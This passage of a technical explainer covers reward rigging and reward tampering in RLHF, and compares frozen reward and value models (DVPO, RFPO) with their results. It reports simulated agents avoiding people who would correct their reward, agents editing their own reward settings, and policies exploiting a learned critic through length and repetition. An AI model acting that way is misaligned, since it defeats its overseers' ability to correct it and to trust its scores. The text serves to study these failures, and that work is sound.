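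Armstrong and colleagues also tested a small simulated world where the agent can walk to a parent to ask which career to pursue, to some money (the banker's goal) or to a stethoscope (the doctor's goal). Each move costs 0.1 points. If the agent asks neither parent, its reward is the average of the banker and doctor reward functions. When both parents would say "doctor", the trained agent avoided them and took the money. This earned 4.9 points under the averaged reward but −0.1 under the doctor reward. In RLHF, the equivalent would be a policy avoiding outputs that would lead labellers to correct the reward model.

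### Does ordinary joint training create this incentive?

These agents plan ahead, but ordinary joint training rewards each answer only for its current score, with no extra credit for persuading labellers to raise future scores.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, explain when such short-sightedness removes the incentive. In their example, an agent collects rocks and diamonds. Its initial reward function wrongly pays for rocks, but a visit to the user corrects it to pay for diamonds only. The agent can also change the settings itself. They compare three designs:

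- An agent that maximises all its future reward changes the settings to pay for both, then collects both.
- An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and plans as if that function will never change, neither avoids the user nor changes the settings. It ends up collecting diamonds, as intended.

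Alternating updates resemble the last design. Everitt and colleagues find that an agent with this design has no incentive to influence its future reward function if the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and the score depends only on the state of the world.

A policy can still influence the reward model after the incentive to do so is removed. The tomato-watering policy biased what the reward model learned without planning to, because it kept producing comparisons from the same part of the grid. The incentive can also return if training rewards foresight, as one proposal for iterated RLHF does, or if new labels change the reward in the middle of a long task. Rigging is therefore a stronger reason to freeze the reward model when training agents on long tasks than when training a model to write single answers.

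### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable. They compare three instructions to an agent:

- Maximise the reward function that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago. This is uninfluenceable, because the agent can't change the past.
- Maximise the reward function that will be in the envelope in an hour. This is riggable, because the agent can write its own.
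- Maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched you on. This is uninfluenceable again, because whatever the agent writes is irrelevant to what would have been there without it.

The remedy generalises the last instruction. Developers choose a harmless default policy, π₀, and the agent maximises the reward function that the learning process would have produced if π₀ had been acting:

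P(R|μ) = Σ_h P(h|π₀, μ) · P(R|h).

In the simulated world, the default policy walks straight to the mother, so the correct reward is whatever she would say. The table shows how the trained agents did by that standard.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 2.45 | 5.0 |
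| Always agree | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent wastes moves walking to the mother for an answer it already has. In the third row, it asks the father because he is closer, and pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree.

A rough equivalent in RLHF would be to keep collecting comparisons during training, but only between outputs of the reference policy. The reward model could keep learning, and the policy couldn't affect what it learned. But few of those pairs would include the overrated output C from the earlier example, however often the trained policy wrote it, so the main benefit of fresh labels would be lost. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a similar trade-off: a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

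Everitt and colleagues describe a way to keep learning from the agent's own experience, which is probably the best reply to the argument for freezing the critic. The agent treats the true reward as unknown and each label as evidence about it, so it would learn nothing from a label if it knew it had tricked the labeller. Under assumptions similar to the earlier ones, its only incentive with the labels is to make them more informative.

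Designers have to specify how labels relate to the true reward, and if they get this wrong, the agent may ignore valid corrections or press people too hard for information. Assistance games, in which an assistant helps a user without directly observing their shared goal, take the same approach. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note in *AssistanceZero* that researchers had explored these games only in simple settings, partly because planning under this kind of uncertainty is computationally hard.

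### A reward the policy can't change can still be wrong

A frozen reward model's weights are set before the first policy update, so nothing the policy writes can change them unless the policy gains access to the files that store them. But the reward model may already be wrong. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with a reward from gaming it, and freezing doesn't prevent gaming. If the reward model overrates a type of response, the policy can't make it overrate that type any further, but it can still produce such responses more often.

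A reward can also become wrong because people change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He would currently rate this at −100 each time, but at +100 once he became a believer. A reward that changes with Bob's views makes converting him worthwhile over three steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A reward fixed while he is a sceptic avoids this.

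But if developers freeze the reward while Bob is a believer, the best policy keeps him one. If he later changed his mind on his own, the policy would convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Periodically retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob, still a believer, would ask for more of the same.

This concern applies to systems that interact with the same people over time, such as a therapy chatbot. A policy that summarises stored Reddit posts can't change anyone's views during training. Updating the reward doesn't avoid the problem either. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing. They argue that ordinary RLHF most closely resembles maximising people's judgement after the fact, which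 can reward a policy for flattering labellers or hiding information from them.

### DVPO: freezing the value function as well

In standard RLHF, the value function keeps training even though the reward model is frozen. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, argue that this continued training is redundant. If no new labels arrive during the run, everything the value function learns about preferences comes from the reward model, which learned it from the original data. They therefore train a value function on that data in advance and freeze it, a method they call Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO).

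The frozen network, called the global value model, estimates Q(τ, s, a), the final reward to expect after adding token a to prefix s. The extra input τ is a sample of questions and answers from the policy, meant to tell the network which policy will finish the text. Training minimises the squared difference between successive predictions:

( r_t + γ Q(τ, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) − Q(τ, s_t, a_t) )².

The reward r_t is zero until the last token, where it is the score of the whole answer. If the data contains only pairwise preferences, the preferred answer scores +1 and the other −1. During policy training, PPO uses the global value model's estimates directly as advantages, so it needs no separate reward model.

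Huang and colleagues support the method with a lemma: if both approaches estimate the current policy's values accurately, they give nearly the same policy gradient. The lemma is correct, but it assumes the accuracy that is in dispute, since a frozen network may become inaccurate as the policy changes. In the earlier example, the correct value of the prefix "Landlord kept" rose from 0.8 to 1.8 as the policy got better at completing it. If "Landlord withheld" was worth 1.2 throughout, a value function frozen at the start would still favour "withheld" after "kept" had become the better choice. Updating the value function adds information about the policy, though none about preferences.

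An outdated value function matters more in DVPO than in PPO with λ = 1. PPO with λ = 1 uses the value function only as a baseline, so an outdated one adds noise but no bias. In DVPO, the value network's errors become part of what the policy maximises.

The results were good nonetheless. The table compares DVPO with PPO on two benchmarks that use language models as judges.

| Starting model | Arena-Hard, PPO | Arena-Hard, DVPO | AlpacaEval 2, PPO | AlpacaEval 2, DVPO |
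|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 13.5 | 15.1 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 19.4 | 24.7 | 19.6 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 36.3 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 42.6 |

The global value model also identified the preferred answer more often than PPO's value function (68.1% against 60.6% with Llama 3 8B). On prompts from a different dataset, the figures were 63.3% and 57.5%. But PPO trains its value function to predict the current policy's returns, not to identify preferred answers.

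With the 3-billion-parameter model, DVPO used 34% less memory per GPU than PPO and took 43% less time per step. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it used 23% less memory and took 32% less time, so the memory saving was below the 30–40% claimed in the paper's introduction. Compared with GRPO, which has no value function to train, DVPO used only 6% less memory on the larger model and took 17% less time.

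Huang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail when conditions change a lot, and that a frozen network can't use new labels. They suggest occasionally updating the network with new preference data, which would bring back a slow form of joint training.

### RFPO: a frozen value function as the reward

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li et al., 2026) provides the most detailed record of a frozen value function used as the reward. In its method, Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), one network supplies both the reward and the baseline. The network learned from verified answers to maths problems, not from human preferences, and all the experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model.

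The team first ran ordinary PPO with an answer checker for 800 steps. With γ = λ = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the value function learns to predict the probability of success from any prefix. After 563,200 checked attempts, it ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one about 96% of the time. The team then froze the value function, took the policy from step 700, and trained that policy further without the checker.

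Keeping the critic fixed might work because the correctness of a finished solution does not depend on the policy, so the critic's score at the end of an answer does not go out of date as the policy changes. Scores for half-finished solutions can go out of date, because their value depends on how the current policy would complete them.

#### The length exploit

Li and colleagues first used the network's score at the last token as the reward. The policy almost stopped reasoning. Its responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and accuracy on validation problems fell by 17 points. Meanwhile, the gap between the average score and the true success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70. (This run used an earlier policy and value function. A similar run with the final pair shortened responses by 35% in 87 steps.)

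The network had correctly learned that long answers are more often wrong, but it also gave lower scores to long answers that were right. Among correct answers, the average score fell from 0.92 for the shortest to 0.61 for the longest that finished within the token limit. The policy could therefore gain up to about 0.3 points just by writing shorter answers.

To fix this, the team corrected the score for length and turned it into a yes-or-no reward:

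reward = 1 if v − b(length) > 0.5215, and 0 otherwise,

where v is the network's score at the last token. The correction b measures how the score changes with length among answers with the same outcome, so it keeps the real difference between correct and incorrect answers. The team fitted it and the threshold to 512 checked attempts, and the rule agreed with the checker on 93.4% of them.

Both the threshold and the length correction were necessary. With a threshold but no length correction, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps. With a full correction for length but no threshold, accuracy on the AIME 2026 maths competition rose from about 21% to 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak for PPO with the checker. Accuracy then fell to 16.2% as responses grew longer and began repeating their answers dozens of times. The threshold removes the incentive for this, because an answer that already passes gains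 nothing from a higher score.

#### How well it matched PPO

After 300 further steps, RFPO averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for PPO with the checker. The starting policy had already scored 40.0%, so RFPO gained only 1.1 points and PPO only 1.8. Each result comes from a single checkpoint.

The frozen network's accuracy in ranking the policy's later answers did not decline significantly over 310 steps. The estimates are fairly uncertain, though, and in one of the two RFPO runs tested, the data are compatible with a total drop of about six percentage points.

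The threshold became less reliable during training. At the start, the share of training answers that received the reward was 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the share that were correct. By step 300, the gap was 4.5 to 5.4 points. The policy's accuracy on those problems rose by only one or two points, so most of the increase in reward came from wrong answers that passed the threshold. When the checker graded a random half of the answers, the final gap was only 1.3 points.

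RFPO failed when the team limited responses to 1,024 tokens. Only 0.7% of responses finished, so the network was scoring fragments unlike most of its training data. Only 21% of the responses it scored above the threshold were correct. Training raised the success rate under the limit from 5.5% to 19.3%, but validation accuracy when responses had room to finish fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. After the team refitted the length correction and threshold, a limit of 4,096 tokens worked, even though about half the responses were still unfinished.

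Freezing the value function cut the time per step by 28% and the compute for a 300-step run from 388 to 281 GPU-hours. Training the network beforehand took 901 GPU-hours. That training also produced the starting policy, but a team that needed only the value function would have to complete about nine 300-step runs to save as much compute as the training used.

### When a frozen reward holds up

In RFPO, the frozen network maintained its ranking accuracy while the policy's answers stayed similar to those the network had learned from. That accuracy declined significantly in only one of the runs tested, where the share of attempts that finished fell from 36% to 2%. A frozen critic can still fail on a subject with checkable answers, as Cooper's frozen reward model for maths led to a collapse by around step 120. A KL penalty isn't always needed to limit how far the policy moves. RFPO used none,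 but it took one small policy step per large batch.

Those small steps also weaken one argument for freezing the value function. Li and colleagues reviewed 74 of their runs. Training became unstable in 23 of the 29 that took several policy steps per batch, but in only 8 of the 45 that took one. All seven single-step PPO runs with a value function that kept learning were stable. The runs differed in other ways too, but the results suggest that the update method causes much of the instability that people blame on value functions. DVPO's PPO baseline made four passes over very small batches, so part of DVPO's advantage may come from being compared with a weak baseline.

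Capping the reward helps because it limits what the policy can gain from an error. In the example with outputs A, B and C, the reward model's scores were 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Suppose every score above 0.6 counts as 1 and every other score as 0. A and C then earn the same reward and B earns none, so however weak the KL penalty, the policy drops B and keeps A and C in their original ratio of 49 to 2. Average true quality rises to 0.88, higher than any KL penalty achieved with the uncapped scores. But if the threshold were 0.63, only C would pass, and quality would fall toward 0.4. Setting the threshold therefore requires a sample of trusted labels, and a cap gives no extra reward for answers that are better than acceptable.

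The threshold can also become outdated, so developers need to keep checking the policy's current outputs. The labels for this check don't have to be used in training. If the frozen reward and the trusted labels disagree on about 10% of answers, checking 500 answers would estimate the gap between the reward rate and the true success rate to within about three percentage points. That is precise enough to have revealed RFPO's five-point gap by step 300. For human preferences, the check would compare the reward model's choices with people's on pairs of recent outputs.

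When a check shows that a frozen reward has stopped tracking quality, developers can stop training and keep an earlier checkpoint. The RFPO run with a length correction but no threshold peaked around step 110 and had fallen below its starting point by step 257, so stopping early could have preserved some of the gain. Choosing the best of many noisy evaluations exaggerates that gain, especially on a test with only 30 problems. After correcting for this, Li and colleagues put the peak at 25.7%, still above the 21.4% to 22.7% for runs with the yes-or-no reward. Improving the policy further would take a better reward, which requires new information.
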